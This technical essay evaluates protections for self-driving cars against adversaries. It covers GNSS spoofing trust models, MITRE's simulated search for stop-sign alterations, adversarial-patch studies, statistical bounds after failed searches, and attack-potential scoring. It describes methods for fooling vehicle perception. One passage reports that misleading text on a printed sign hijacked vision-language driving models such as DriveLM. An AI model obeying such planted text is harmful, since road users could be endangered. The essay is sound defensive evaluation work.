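MITRE's trust models began with the simpler question of whether a satellite receiver's computed position is trustworthy. An attacker can spoof a receiver by broadcasting signals that imitate those from satellites. *Probabilistic Models for Assured Position, Navigation, and Timing* (2018) argued that standard ways of estimating position are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation. It proposed open-universe probability models, which allow for uncertainty about what exists, including working sensors and adversaries.

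*Systems and methods for satellite-based navigation* (Molina-Markham, 2022), a patent filed in 2019, describes a system that computes several positions from different sets of signals and checks each one for inconsistencies. For a vehicle on a road, for example, a position far from any road or well above the ground is suspicious. The system reports the most trusted position and reduces the influence of signals that led to less trusted ones.

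The checks carry different weights. In the patent's example, if a dedicated spoofing detector reports a fault, the probability that nobody has manipulated the position is at most 0.3. A mismatch in elevation or distance from the road has less effect. These weights seem to be design choices rather than measurements.

*Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Trust Inference Engine*, a 2020 article in Inside GNSS by Molina-Markham and his MITRE colleague Joseph Rushanan, developed the approach further. One of its models has three scenarios: no adversary, an adversary who alters position and velocity, and one who alters the clock. Each scenario has a prior probability, and five monitors of the signals and the computed position supply the evidence. The engine calculates a posterior for the scenarios and converts it into a score for the user. The 2022 planner model has much the same structure, but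 it also needs a definition of valid behaviour, because a planner's decision isn't simply right or wrong in the way a position is.

The article also explains why the engine compares readings with a whole distribution instead of a threshold. In one test, a stationary receiver's computed position moved abnormally little between readings during the attack. A monitor that raises an alert only when the position jumps too far would have missed this. The probabilistic monitor measures how likely the readings are under the prior, so it also treats unusual steadiness as evidence of an attack.

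In another example, the false positions stayed on the road, so the road check found nothing wrong. A mismatch in elevation alone could lower the trust score only to around 0.5, and an adversary who knew about both checks would presumably try to match the elevation too. Molina-Markham and Rushanan accept that someone still has to model how the monitors depend on one another. Repeated frames present the same difficulty.

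### Trust in what other vehicles report

If a car's own view of a sign is doubtful, reports from other vehicles could help, but those might also be false. R. Spencer Hallyburton and Miroslav Pajic of Duke University designed the multi-agent trust estimator (MATE) for this problem and presented it at a computer security conference in 2025. MATE estimates trust separately for each agent (a vehicle or other member of the network that shares sensor data) and for each object the agents track.

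MATE first works out what each agent should be able to see. It traces rays through the agent's lidar data to find the areas that objects block from view, so that a car doesn't lose trust for failing to report a pedestrian behind a truck. Earlier methods assumed a field of view with a fixed shape, such as a circle, and could have penalised that car unfairly.

*Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) applies trust estimation to drones. Each drone compares another drone's reports with what the other drone should have seen from its position. The comparison produces a value and a confidence, both between 0 and 1, which update the trust in the other drone and in the objects it reported. When the drones combine their data, reports from trusted drones have more influence. MATE weights its agents in the same way, and flags or removes objects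 whose trust has fallen.

The drone version represents trust as a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of good and bad evidence. In an invented example with the simplest update, which adds one count per report, suppose a drone starts with nine good counts and one bad, for an average trust of 0.9. After ten reports that contradict everyone else's, it has nine good and eleven bad, and its average trust is 0.45. A new drone that started with one of each would have an average trust of 0.08 after the same ten reports. An attacker who takes over a drone with a good record therefore keeps some influence for longer.

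The simulated attackers are compromised members of the network that share false data. Because they are insiders, cryptographic checks don't stop them. Without trust estimates, even one of them can corrupt the shared picture in a large network. In repeated drone simulations with random variations in sensor noise, communications and attackers, the system detected misbehaving drones and recovered an accurate picture of the objects on the ground. It was more resilient with more drones, and accurate prior information was important. If two drones see mostly different areas, they have little to compare, and the system has to rely on how much it trusted each one beforehand.

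Sharing data also brings back the problem of repeated evidence, because a report can travel around the network and return as if it were a new observation. To reduce this risk, Hallyburton and Pajic combine the data using a cautious algorithm that assumes the sources may be correlated.

These results are encouraging for a network with a few compromised agents. The method might do worse if compromised agents outnumbered honest ones in some area and all reported the same false object, because trust depends partly on agreement with others. It also addresses attacks from within the network, which a person who puts a sticker on a sign can't access. Against that person, the method would mainly help by comparing views of the sign from several angles, since the alteration may work from only some of them.

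### Does tampering have a stable frequency?

The one-in-10,000 figure in the stop-sign example is invented, and a real evaluator would struggle to find a better one. Fading and overhanging branches affect a fairly steady share of signs each year, so past counts are a reasonable guide. They are a weaker guide to tampering, which depends on what people decide to do. In Denver, one man with a car full of cones went from no recorded incidents to about 30 within three months of Waymo's arrival. MITRE's protection uses Poisson distributions for the disturbances it expects near real stop signs. These are the standard choice for independent events that occur at a steady average rate, so they describe accidents better than repeated, deliberate acts by one person.

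Terrorism analysts have argued for years about how to estimate the risk from adversaries. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, contrast natural and engineering hazards, which probabilistic methods handle well, with adversaries who can observe a defender's weaknesses. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an estimate can become wrong because the attacker knows it. For example, if experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker knows the ranking, he avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work. He chooses the third, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen. In a companion piece, Brown and Cox (2011) add that such a judgment can be less accurate than a random guess.

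Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In another of their examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has 60%. An attacker with no further information would choose B, so a defender might put the whole defence into stopping B, which would save an expected 540,000 lives. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. Dividing the defence between the two plans would then save 576,000.

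The same thing could happen with stop signs. An adversary who can test alterations on his own copy of the detectors will use one that works, so the car won't face an average alteration. This undermines the likelihood as well as the prior.

One response is to avoid the prior. *Probabilistic Detection of GNSS Spoofing using Opportunistic Information* (Liu and Papadimitratos, 2023) bases its spoofing detector on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result that identifies the test that catches the most attacks at a given false-alarm rate. An evaluator can report the detection and false-alarm rates without knowing how common attacks are. In the stop-sign example, three disagreements in three frames have a probability of 0.0125% at an intact sign and 12.5% at a tampered one, whatever the share of tampered signs. But this approach still needs an assumption about what an attack looks like, and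 it doesn't establish how far to trust a particular alert.

The other response is to state the assumptions about the adversary and vary them. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) treat a probability as the analyst's belief, so it doesn't have to be a stable frequency. The analyst can draw an imagined opponent's goals, beliefs and resources from stated distributions, work out his best action, and repeat this many times to estimate how likely each action is. The method also allows for uncertainty about how the opponent decides, which is useful because the man in the January attack may not have been calculating. Banks and colleagues prefer this to assuming the most damaging attack, which tends to lead to expensive defences. They admit that the probability of each action is usually the hardest quantity to obtain.

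The table shows how changing the assumptions in the stop-sign example affects the posterior after five disagreements in a row. In every case, the detectors disagree in 5% of frames at an intact sign.

| Share of signs tampered | Disagree in 50% of frames under tampering | In 20% | In 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 1% | 0.001% |

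An error in the prior is fairly easy to correct when the detectors disagree in half the frames. If tampering is ten times rarer than assumed, one more disagreement offsets the error. The error also might not change the decision. If running a stop sign is 200 times as bad as a needless alert, the car should raise an alert whenever the posterior probability of tampering is above 0.5%. After three disagreements, the posterior is between 1% and 50% for all three priors in the table, so the car should raise an alert whichever prior is used.

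This is close to Brown and Cox's recommendation to consider a range of possible probabilities and choose the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. They object only to relying on a single estimate that leaves out what an attacker might learn, not to modelling that learning. An evaluator using the MITRE approach can meet their objection by reporting a range of priors.

The right-hand column shows a more serious problem. If an alteration makes both detectors fail in the same way, they disagree no more often than usual, and no number of frames will reveal the alteration. MITRE's assumption that any correlation is equally likely under tampering doesn't solve this, because an adversary can look for an alteration that keeps the correlation normal. Driving past intact signs won't expose the weakness either, so the evaluator has to search for such an alteration.

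## Comparing two protections against an altered stop sign

MITRE's PARAPET demonstration is a small but complete example of searching for an alteration that defeats a protection. Molina-Markham and colleagues compared two protections for a simulated car approaching altered stop signs, then tested three of the signs on a real vehicle.

### The threat and the two protections

The adversary wants to keep the car from confidently recognizing a stop sign until it is too late to brake. He has no access to the car or its data. He can put a printed pattern on parts of the sign and change how the sign is mounted, but the sign must stay octagonal, and he can't change anything as the car approaches.

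The adversary does know one object detector, Faster R-CNN, completely. Anyone can download it, so the team assumed that he has its structure and weights. They also assumed that he has as much time as he needs to compute the pattern. The pattern comes from ShapeShifter, a 2018 method that makes Faster R-CNN misread an object across a range of distances, angles and lighting conditions.

Five numbers describe each disturbance: the strength of the pattern, and how far the sign departs from its standard height, roll, pitch and yaw. Roll turns the sign like a wheel, pitch tips it forwards or backwards, and yaw turns it left or right. The team limited all five because somebody will notice an obvious change, and an adversary who makes the sign unrecognisable to people could simply have replaced it with something else.

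The protected decision is to brake in time for the sign or, if the protection detects a possible disturbance, to alert the driver and begin the transition to a minimal risk condition.

One protection is the sensor-fusion model from the previous section, with Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 as its two detectors. The other never raises an alert. This baseline shows what the adversary achieves unopposed, but it is easy to beat.

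### Ranking the outcomes

The objective function rates a disturbance by what happens to the car.

| Outcome | Rating of the disturbance |
|---|---|
| The car misses the sign and the protection gives no alert | Effective |
| The alert comes too late to brake, or so late that braking is unsafe | Moderately effective |
| The alert is needless, because the car would probably have seen the sign and stopped | Mildly effective |

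With the braking figures used earlier, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 15 metres to stop under firm braking at 5 metres per second squared, or about 11 metres under full braking at 8 metres per second squared. An alert 10 metres from the stopping point is too late, one at 13 metres requires hard braking, and one at 40 metres leaves plenty of room. If a person needs two seconds to take over, the firm stop takes 30 metres. An alert at 25 metres would then be early enough for software but too late for the driver, so the evaluator has to decide who is responding before calling an alert late.

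The function also favours disturbances that people are less likely to notice, judged by the strength of the pattern and how far the sign is from its normal position. This is reasonable on a busy street, where somebody might report a strange-looking sign, but less so for a robotaxi on an empty road at night with nobody on board responsible for watching signs. Combining effectiveness and visibility in one score can also hide a serious failure, because a conspicuous pattern that always works might score the same as a subtle one that only delays the alert. An evaluator could avoid this by reporting the two separately.

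Low scores are supposed to be good for the adversary. By the team's definition, a score falls below a chosen threshold only when the disturbance is likely enough to cause a violation. But the team also says that scores trend slightly downward for larger disturbances because the function penalises them for being obvious. A penalty on the adversary ought to raise the score. Anyone who reuses the function should first check whether low scores favour the adversary in a case with a known answer, such as a sign hidden under a sheet.

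### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next test

Each simulation took about an hour to compute, which is too long to try settings in bulk. Testing three values for each of the five parameters would require 243 simulations and take ten days. Testing twenty values for each would take 365 years.

A search can be much more efficient if it can calculate which small change to the settings would lower the score fastest. That requires a score that is cheap to compute and changes smoothly, and a simulated drive usually offers neither. Its result may also vary from run to run. Bayesian optimisation is designed for slow, noisy tests of this kind, and it works as follows:

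1. Run a batch of tests with varied settings and record the scores.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For any untested setting, the model gives a predicted score and an estimate of how wrong the prediction could be. Predictions are usually more certain close to settings already tested.
3. Use the model to pick the setting most worth testing next.
4. Run that test, add the result to the data, refit the model and pick again, until a disturbance succeeds or the time runs out.

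The rule for picking a setting is called the acquisition function. PARAPET uses expected improvement, the average amount by which a new test should beat the best score so far, counting a test that doesn't beat it as zero.

Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.70. Setting A is close to earlier tests, and the model predicts either 0.68 or 0.70 with equal probability. Its expected improvement is half of 0.02, or 0.01. Setting B is in an unexplored region. The model gives it a 25% chance of scoring 0.50 and a 75% chance of scoring 0.90. Its average score is 0.80, which is worse than A's 0.69, but its expected improvement is a quarter of 0.20, or 0.05. The search therefore tries B. (A real model would use a continuous range of scores, but the reasoning is the same.)

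An adversary could use the same method if he had a copy of the protected system to practise on.

### What 250 simulations found

The team ran 45 drives to set the protection's priors, 100 with altered signs to start the search, and another 150 with altered signs as iterations of Bayesian optimisation. At an hour each, the 250 drives with altered signs come to just over ten days.

None of the 150 iterations produced a disturbance that made the car behave invalidly under the sensor-fusion protection. The next section discusses what this result implies about the effort a real adversary would need.

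The scores from the search were similar to those from the 100 starting runs, so the guidance had no obvious benefit. Perhaps there was nothing better to find within the limits, or perhaps 100 starting points in five dimensions were too few for the model to learn from. Also running 150 random settings would have shown whether the search did better than chance.

The scores suggest another difficulty. For physical tests, the team chose the disturbances with the minimum, mean and maximum scores, which were 0.68, 0.70 and 1.00. Since the mean is only 0.02 above the minimum, nearly all the scores must be close to the minimum. By the team's definition, the average disturbance was then almost as good for the adversary as the best one, and the search had only small differences in score to guide it.

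### Three signs in a car park

For the physical tests, the team printed the patterns to scale and set up the signs in an urban car park. They tested at midday under a partly cloudy sky, using a vehicle with a camera and a unit for satellite and inertial positioning.

| Disturbance | Score in simulation | Score with the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Maximum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

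Molina-Markham and colleagues point out that the order is the same in both columns, and conclude that disturbances that work in simulation are likely to work in practice. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because three items have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce a match one time in six. The two lower scores also differ by only 0.02 in simulation, while their simulated and real-vehicle values differ by 0.14 and 0.17, so a second day of testing could easily have reversed their order. The trials better support a more modest claim, that the simulator can distinguish a disturbance the protection handles easily from one it handles less well.

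Simulation and car park scores can also fall in the same order but give different results on a test with a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.75, the protection would have failed twice in simulation and never in the car park. The simulator made the protection look worse than it was, which is the safer kind of error, but three cases are too few to establish that it always does.

The search found no disturbance that defeated the protection, so the team had no successful attack to reproduce. A more useful physical test would use a weaker protection that fails in simulation and check whether it also fails on the road.

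### Why a fixed set of signs is not enough

The sensor-fusion protection is passive, so when it raises no alert, the car does exactly what it would do without protection. The two protections therefore scored about the same on some of the altered signs. Molina-Markham and colleagues observe that a fixed test set of those signs would show no difference between them, although one can detect tampering and the other does nothing.

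That could happen, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary fixed set would fail in this way. The 100 starting runs did show a difference between the two protections, and the tester could have saved those signs and used them as a fixed set.

Their stronger argument is that a fixed set can rank two protections in the wrong order. Suppose a developer keeps a set of 20 altered signs. Protection A handles 19 of them and protection B handles 16. A fails whenever the sign is turned by more than 20 degrees, which happens only once in the set. B fails only at a few narrow combinations of tilt and pattern, but the set happens to include four of these. A scores better, but an adversary experimenting with signs would probably find A's weakness within a few attempts, while finding B's could take hundreds.

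Under standard guidance, test data should be relevant, complete and balanced. The team argues that no fixed set can be complete if it has to include everything an adversary might do. They want the evaluator to search for a way to defeat each protection and compare how hard each was to defeat. The result then depends partly on the quality of the search. If protection A gets 150 search runs and protection B gets 15, B may look stronger only because the evaluator tried less hard to defeat it.

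Fixed sets are still useful for checking quickly whether a software update has brought back an old fault, but they are less useful as evidence about an adversary who responds to the protection. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers stuck printed patches on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances, up to 4.58 metres away. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and their protected versions did so in 12 of 16. However, the researchers had computed the patches against other models, and they left testing against an adversary with access to the protected network for future work.

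In tests of trajectory-scoring planners, one planner, GTRS-Dense, hardly reacted to a printed-style patch, with a collision rate of at most 3.7%. It did much worse when the attacker altered the camera image directly. Bouzidi and colleagues, who ran the study, therefore attribute the good result to the limits of the patch rather than to general robustness. The digital result is a good reason not to call the planner robust after testing one patch, though it isn't evidence about road users.

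### What the search left out

The most important gap in the MITRE experiment is that it used only patterns that ShapeShifter computed to fool Faster R-CNN. The protection's known weak point is an alteration that fools both detectors in the same way. The search varied the pattern's strength and the sign's position, but it didn't target this kind of alteration, which is the most likely to succeed.

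In another respect, the threat model favors the attacker, because it assumes that he knows the detector. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) argue in *Crash Course* that real attackers rarely have a vehicle's model, because manufacturers guard it closely. Even an attacker who only needs to see the model's outputs might have to obtain the target vehicle's recognition system. Assuming a knowledgeable attacker is a sensible precaution, but both detectors in the experiment date from 2018 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the networks in current cars.

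The comparison also lacks a strong baseline. The sensor-fusion protection already has a map of where stop signs should be, so the car could simply stop at every mapped sign, regardless of what the camera detects. This rule would fail at a temporary sign or one put up since the last map update, and the car would stop needlessly where someone had removed a sign. But it would defeat a printed alteration at any correctly mapped sign, and it would have been much harder to outperform than a protection that never alerts.

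Other protections act on the driving or the image instead of only raising an alert. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study in the CARLA simulator, proposes two for an altered stop sign. One adjusts the braking to the car's speed and its distance from the sign, and the other adds a side camera. Adjusted braking could help a car stop in time if it recognises the sign late, but not if it never recognises it. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that recognises the sign from 12 metres away has 7 metres left after reacting, and can stop if it brakes at about 7 metres per second squared.

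Molina-Markham and colleagues were also considering an active protection called denoised smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans up the noise, classifies each copy, and takes the most common answer. This guarantees that changes below a certain size can't alter the result. Their early tests suggested that it reduced accuracy by an amount that depended on its settings. An evaluator would have to count that loss against the protection, because most signs a car passes are intact.

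Results for a stop sign may not apply to other signs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) compared five kinds of misreading on German and American sign data, and making a stop sign read as a speed limit was the hardest, probably because the two look so different. A protection that works against altered stop signs might still fail when someone makes one speed limit sign read as another.

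### Do altered signs still fool cars?

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) was the first report of a printed attack on a commercial car's sign recognition, and its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the car in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four production cars from 2023 and 2024. Of 30 combinations of attack and car function, 28 had no effect. Both successes were against the stop-sign detection of the same car, so the average success rate of 6.67% understates the risk for that car.

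Three of the four cars remember a sign after recognising it, which makes a sign much harder to hide. Suppose the sign is in view for 20 frames and an alteration hides it in 90% of them. A single recognition is enough for the car to remember the sign, so the alteration must hide it in all 20 frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of that is only 12%. Remembering signs also makes a false sign more dangerous. A harmless-looking picture that the car mistakes for a stop sign in only 10% of frames has an 88% chance of fooling the car at least once in 20 frames. Consecutive frames are usually alike, so remembering signs would make less difference in practice.

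Recent results for false signs are much worse. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) made images that look like ordinary logos or graffiti to people but that software recognizes as traffic signs. The images fooled the commercial sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands 97% of the time. In a test on a whole driving system, they caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time. MITRE's threat model covers only an adversary who wants the car to miss a real sign, so an evaluator needs a separate test for false signs.

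Fooling the recognition software doesn't always change how the car drives. In the study of pedestrians in patterned shirts, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found several patterns that the detector often classified as stop signs but that didn't make the car stop. They don't know why and suggest studying it further.

Extra sensors should help in principle, but many researchers have assumed this without testing it. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception. Sixteen of them proposed combining sensors as a defence, often with no evidence that it would stop the attack studied. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which 3D-printed objects evaded every detector tested that combined a camera with lidar.

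Two newer studies tested the effect of disturbing the cameras while the other sensors work normally. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine cameras with radar on recorded data in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. Moderate blurring or lens distortion severely degraded the models' performance, while disturbing only the radar in separate tests had smaller effects. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the models' heavy reliance on the camera. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran two driving agents that use several types of sensor on a simulated route of 1,130 metres. Interference with the cameras cut the agents' driving scores by up to 99%.

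Neither study altered a sign, and spoiling the whole image is a much bigger disturbance than adding a sticker. But the other sensors contribute little to reading signs, because a sign's words and colours reach the car mainly through its cameras. Lidar might still help identify a stop sign by measuring its octagonal outline, which MITRE's adversary can't change.

Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that checks for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. It would probably miss an altered sign, because the alteration is on the sign itself and every camera records it in every frame.

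None of these studies tested altered signs on a robotaxi with lidar and a map of the signs. The production cars in the 2024 tests relied on cameras, and maps did not affect the results. A robotaxi whose map includes the stop signs should be harder to fool, though that is an inference from its design.

Planners that process language as well as images have a different weakness. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports on experiments at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in which a sign with misleading text could make such a model drive through a crosswalk that people were using. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time against one model, DriveLM. Ismail says this isn't necessarily a danger to existing vehicles yet. MITRE's protection wasn't designed for this attack, since two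 detectors can agree about a sign whose words are misleading. Small changes of colour also determined whether the same word worked, so a tester who tried only one version could have recorded a pass.

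## Estimating how much effort an attack takes

An evaluator who fails to defeat a protection still has to estimate how hard it would be for someone else. Two measures are common. Search effort is the number of attempts an adversary needs before a disturbance works. Attack potential is a points score, used in vehicle security standards, for the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment that an attack requires.

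A protection can do well on search effort and badly on attack potential, or the reverse. Suppose an arrangement of traffic cones stops a car only once in 50 tries, but each try takes five minutes and no skill. The search effort is considerable, but the attack potential is close to zero, because someone with no training could manage it in an afternoon. A printed pattern that works the first time but takes a team of experts half a year to compute requires little search effort but a high attack potential.

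### No success in 150 attempts

Search effort is easiest to calculate when the tester draws disturbances at random. Suppose 150 independent draws from the range that the threat model allows all fail. If a share p of that range would have worked, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁵⁰. At p = 1% that is 22%, so 150 failures would be unremarkable. At p = 2% it is just under 5%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 2%. (Dividing 3 by the number of draws gives nearly the same answer.)

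Even at a success rate of 2%, an adversary who guesses at random has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 45% chance within 30, although he needs 50 on average. Waymo recorded about 30 incidents for one man in Denver.

Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 draws without a success, or 125 days at the one hour per simulation that MITRE needed. Lowering it to 0.01% takes more than three years.

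The upper bound on the failure probability also depends on the formula used. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives Hoeffding's inequality as a general bound for runs without a failure. With 150 draws, this bound is about 11%, and lowering it to 2% takes about 4,600 draws. The inequality is valid but loose, so an evaluator who observes no failures should use the exact calculation.

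### Guided searches and better adversaries

The 2% bound doesn't apply to MITRE's 150 iterations, because Bayesian optimisation used earlier scores to choose each setting. If those scores guided the search well, 150 failures are stronger evidence than the same number of random ones, but a badly guided search can miss settings that random draws would probably find. For example, if 5% of the allowed range would defeat the protection, a set of 150 random draws would miss all of it about once in 2,200 sets, while a guided search that stayed in the other 95% would miss it every time.

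A tester can still estimate a success rate from guided runs if they know how much more often the search picked each kind of disturbance than random drawing would have. Importance sampling, which Corso and colleagues describe, corrects for the difference. For example, if a tenth of the allowed signs are turned by more than 20 degrees and the tester spends half of 150 runs on those, each success there counts as 0.1/0.5, or a fifth, of a success. Five such successes and no others give an estimated rate of 0.7%, compared with 3.3% without the correction. The correction works only if every disturbance that could succeed had some chance of being selected. Bayesian optimisation normally picks the single most promising setting each time, so it doesn't provide the selection probabilities that the correction needs.

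A low success rate for random guesses is also weak evidence of how much effort an attack takes when the adversary doesn't guess at random. Suppose the protection fails in one sixty-fourth of the range. A random guesser needs 64 attempts on average, while someone who can tell after each attempt which half of the remaining range holds the weakness needs six. Real feedback is rarely that good, but an attacker can still learn something from a car that brakes a little late.

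After a failed search, the tool from Molina-Markham and colleagues is meant to estimate how many attempts an adversary would need if he searched in a similar way. An evaluator should therefore report the search method along with the number of attempts, and reserve some runs for random draws, which at least give a valid bound.

### How much of the range the tests covered

Testers also use coverage to decide when to stop. Corso and colleagues describe three kinds.

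Probabilistic coverage is complete when the tester can say with high confidence that the failure probability is below a chosen threshold. The 2% bound, for example, depends on how the tester draws the disturbances, so drawing them differently could give a different rate for the same car.

Disturbance-space coverage measures how well the tests fill the range of possible disturbances. One such measure, dispersion, is the radius of the largest gap. If a sign can be turned up to 25 degrees either way and the tester tries −20, 0 and 20 degrees, the largest gap has a radius of 10 degrees. These tests would not reveal a weakness that appears only between 8 and 12 degrees. For a fixed number of tests, the gaps grow quickly as parameters are added. MITRE's disturbances had five parameters, and 150 tests spread over five parameters are about as dense as a grid with fewer than three values for each.

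Another version, star discrepancy, is the largest difference between any region's share of the tests and its share of the range. A value of 0 means the tests are spread perfectly evenly. If 60% of the tests fall in a region that makes up 10% of the range, the discrepancy is at least 0.5. A guided search deliberately concentrates its tests, so it scores badly on this measure even when it works well.

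State-space coverage measures the share of the car's possible states, such as combinations of speed and distance from the sign, that occurred during testing. It is useful when the adversary acts over many seconds and there are too many possible sequences of actions to sample properly. Its weakness is that the adversary's actions cannot produce some states. If they can produce only 30% of them, coverage never exceeds 30%, however long the test runs. Testers can instead track how fast coverage grows and stop when new tests add almost nothing.

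*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) reports coverage and failures separately, which makes sense. But even 99% coverage offers limited reassurance against an adversary, who may look for the remaining 1%.

### Estimating what a failed search missed

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) addresses what a tester can conclude when a guided search finds no failure. The method divides the range of disturbances into regions, runs some tests in each, and fits each region with a separate statistical model of the kind used in Bayesian optimisation. It classes a region as safe for the time being if even a pessimistic prediction of the safety score stays above zero throughout the region, and as failing if even an optimistic prediction stays below zero. It splits the undecided regions and tests them further. Finally, it estimates the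 probability that failures exist and the share of the range they occupy.

This is the most useful tool here for an evaluator in MITRE's position, partly because it can also assess tests that another search produced. It requires that the same disturbance always produce the same result, which simulated drives don't guarantee, and that the score change smoothly within small areas. Pedrielli and colleagues demonstrated it on standard mathematical functions and an F-16 aircraft benchmark, not on a car with an adversary nearby.

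Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reported that practitioners were asking what assurance they get from a campaign that exposes no bugs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology, where continuing to find new species suggests that many remain undiscovered. The Good-Turing estimator calculates the probability that the next test shows a new behaviour as roughly the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If five behaviours each appeared only once in 1,000 simulated drives, the estimate is 0.5%.

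The estimate assumes that the tester keeps sampling in the same way, but a guided search changes how it samples as it runs. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work that found existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk in guided fuzzing, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes checking related estimators on artificial programs whose true answer is known, which suggests that nobody should rely on these estimators heavily yet.

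For driving simulations, *WM-Cov* (2026) offers a stopping rule. The tester may stop when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure probability has a narrow enough margin of error, no gaps remain in the required categories, and there are few simulator artefacts. The rule is sensible for deciding whether more of the same testing is worthwhile, but a search that is stuck also stops adding coverage and finding failures.

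Kim and colleagues used SafePlanner to test Apollo's planner, and also ran a purely random search for nine hours. The random search found four distinct faults and nothing new after the third hour, while the full tool found ten. A tester who used only the random search, and stopped when it no longer found new faults, would have missed at least six.

Road testing also has a zero-failure formula. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the safety standard ISO 21448 sets the distance a vehicle must drive without a hazardous event at −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate of such events and α is the accepted chance of passing a vehicle that is no better than that rate. For one event per million kilometres and α = 5%, the distance is about 3 million kilometres. According to the study, the driving must also cover the relevant hazardous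 scenarios, known and unknown. Driving with no adversary present doesn't cover attacks, whatever the distance.

The estimate should also account for the simulator's errors, as *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues. If only half of the disturbances that work on the road also work in the simulator, a 2% bound in simulation means a 4% bound on the road.

### What code coverage leaves out

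Code coverage is easier to measure than any of these, but high coverage does not necessarily mean the search was thorough. SafePlanner ran 83.63% of the planner's functions at least once (function coverage) and reached 63.22% of the possible outcomes at the points where the code branches (decision coverage).

Both figures are shares of a reduced total, because Kim and colleagues left out unreachable code, code that runs only after a configuration change, and code for scenarios outside their scope. They tested 30 of the 80 possible transitions between Apollo's driving situations, always with one other vehicle travelling in the same direction, so a planner could reach 100% on this measure without being tested with a pedestrian.

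Some of the gaps are harmless because much of the code that never ran handles start-up failures and system errors. The code that makes the car creep forward during a right turn at traffic lights also never ran, because the car was always going too fast to trigger it. An adversary who could slow the car down at that moment might reach this untested code.

More seriously, code can run many times without meeting the one combination of numbers that makes it fail. In one fault that SafePlanner found, Apollo did not change lane because it measured 3.88 metres between lane centres and its limit was 3.8. The same comparison runs in every successful lane change. Decision coverage is complete for that line once tests have produced both outcomes, even if no test has tried the distances where the outcome is wrong. The fault that makes Apollo treat an empty lane as blocked similarly depends on a few centimetres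 of lane width.

### Attack potential in points

None of these search measures takes account of who makes the attempts. Attack potential does. ISO/SAE 21434, the main standard for vehicle cybersecurity, gives it as one example of how to rate an attack's feasibility. The rater scores five factors and adds them up. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the standard's example values:

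| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a month 4; up to six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

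A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. An attack with more points is harder to carry out, so it gets a lower feasibility rating.

Sources disagree about how many points to give an attack that takes up to six months. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, give 10 rather than 17, but they are describing EVITA, an older scheme. Breier and Hou cite the annex of ISO/SAE 21434, so 17 is the figure to use under that standard. For an expert who needs six months, specialised equipment and nothing else, using 10 instead of 17 lowers the total from 27 to 20 and changes the rating from very low to low. EVITA also splits the easiest band in two, at 9 points.

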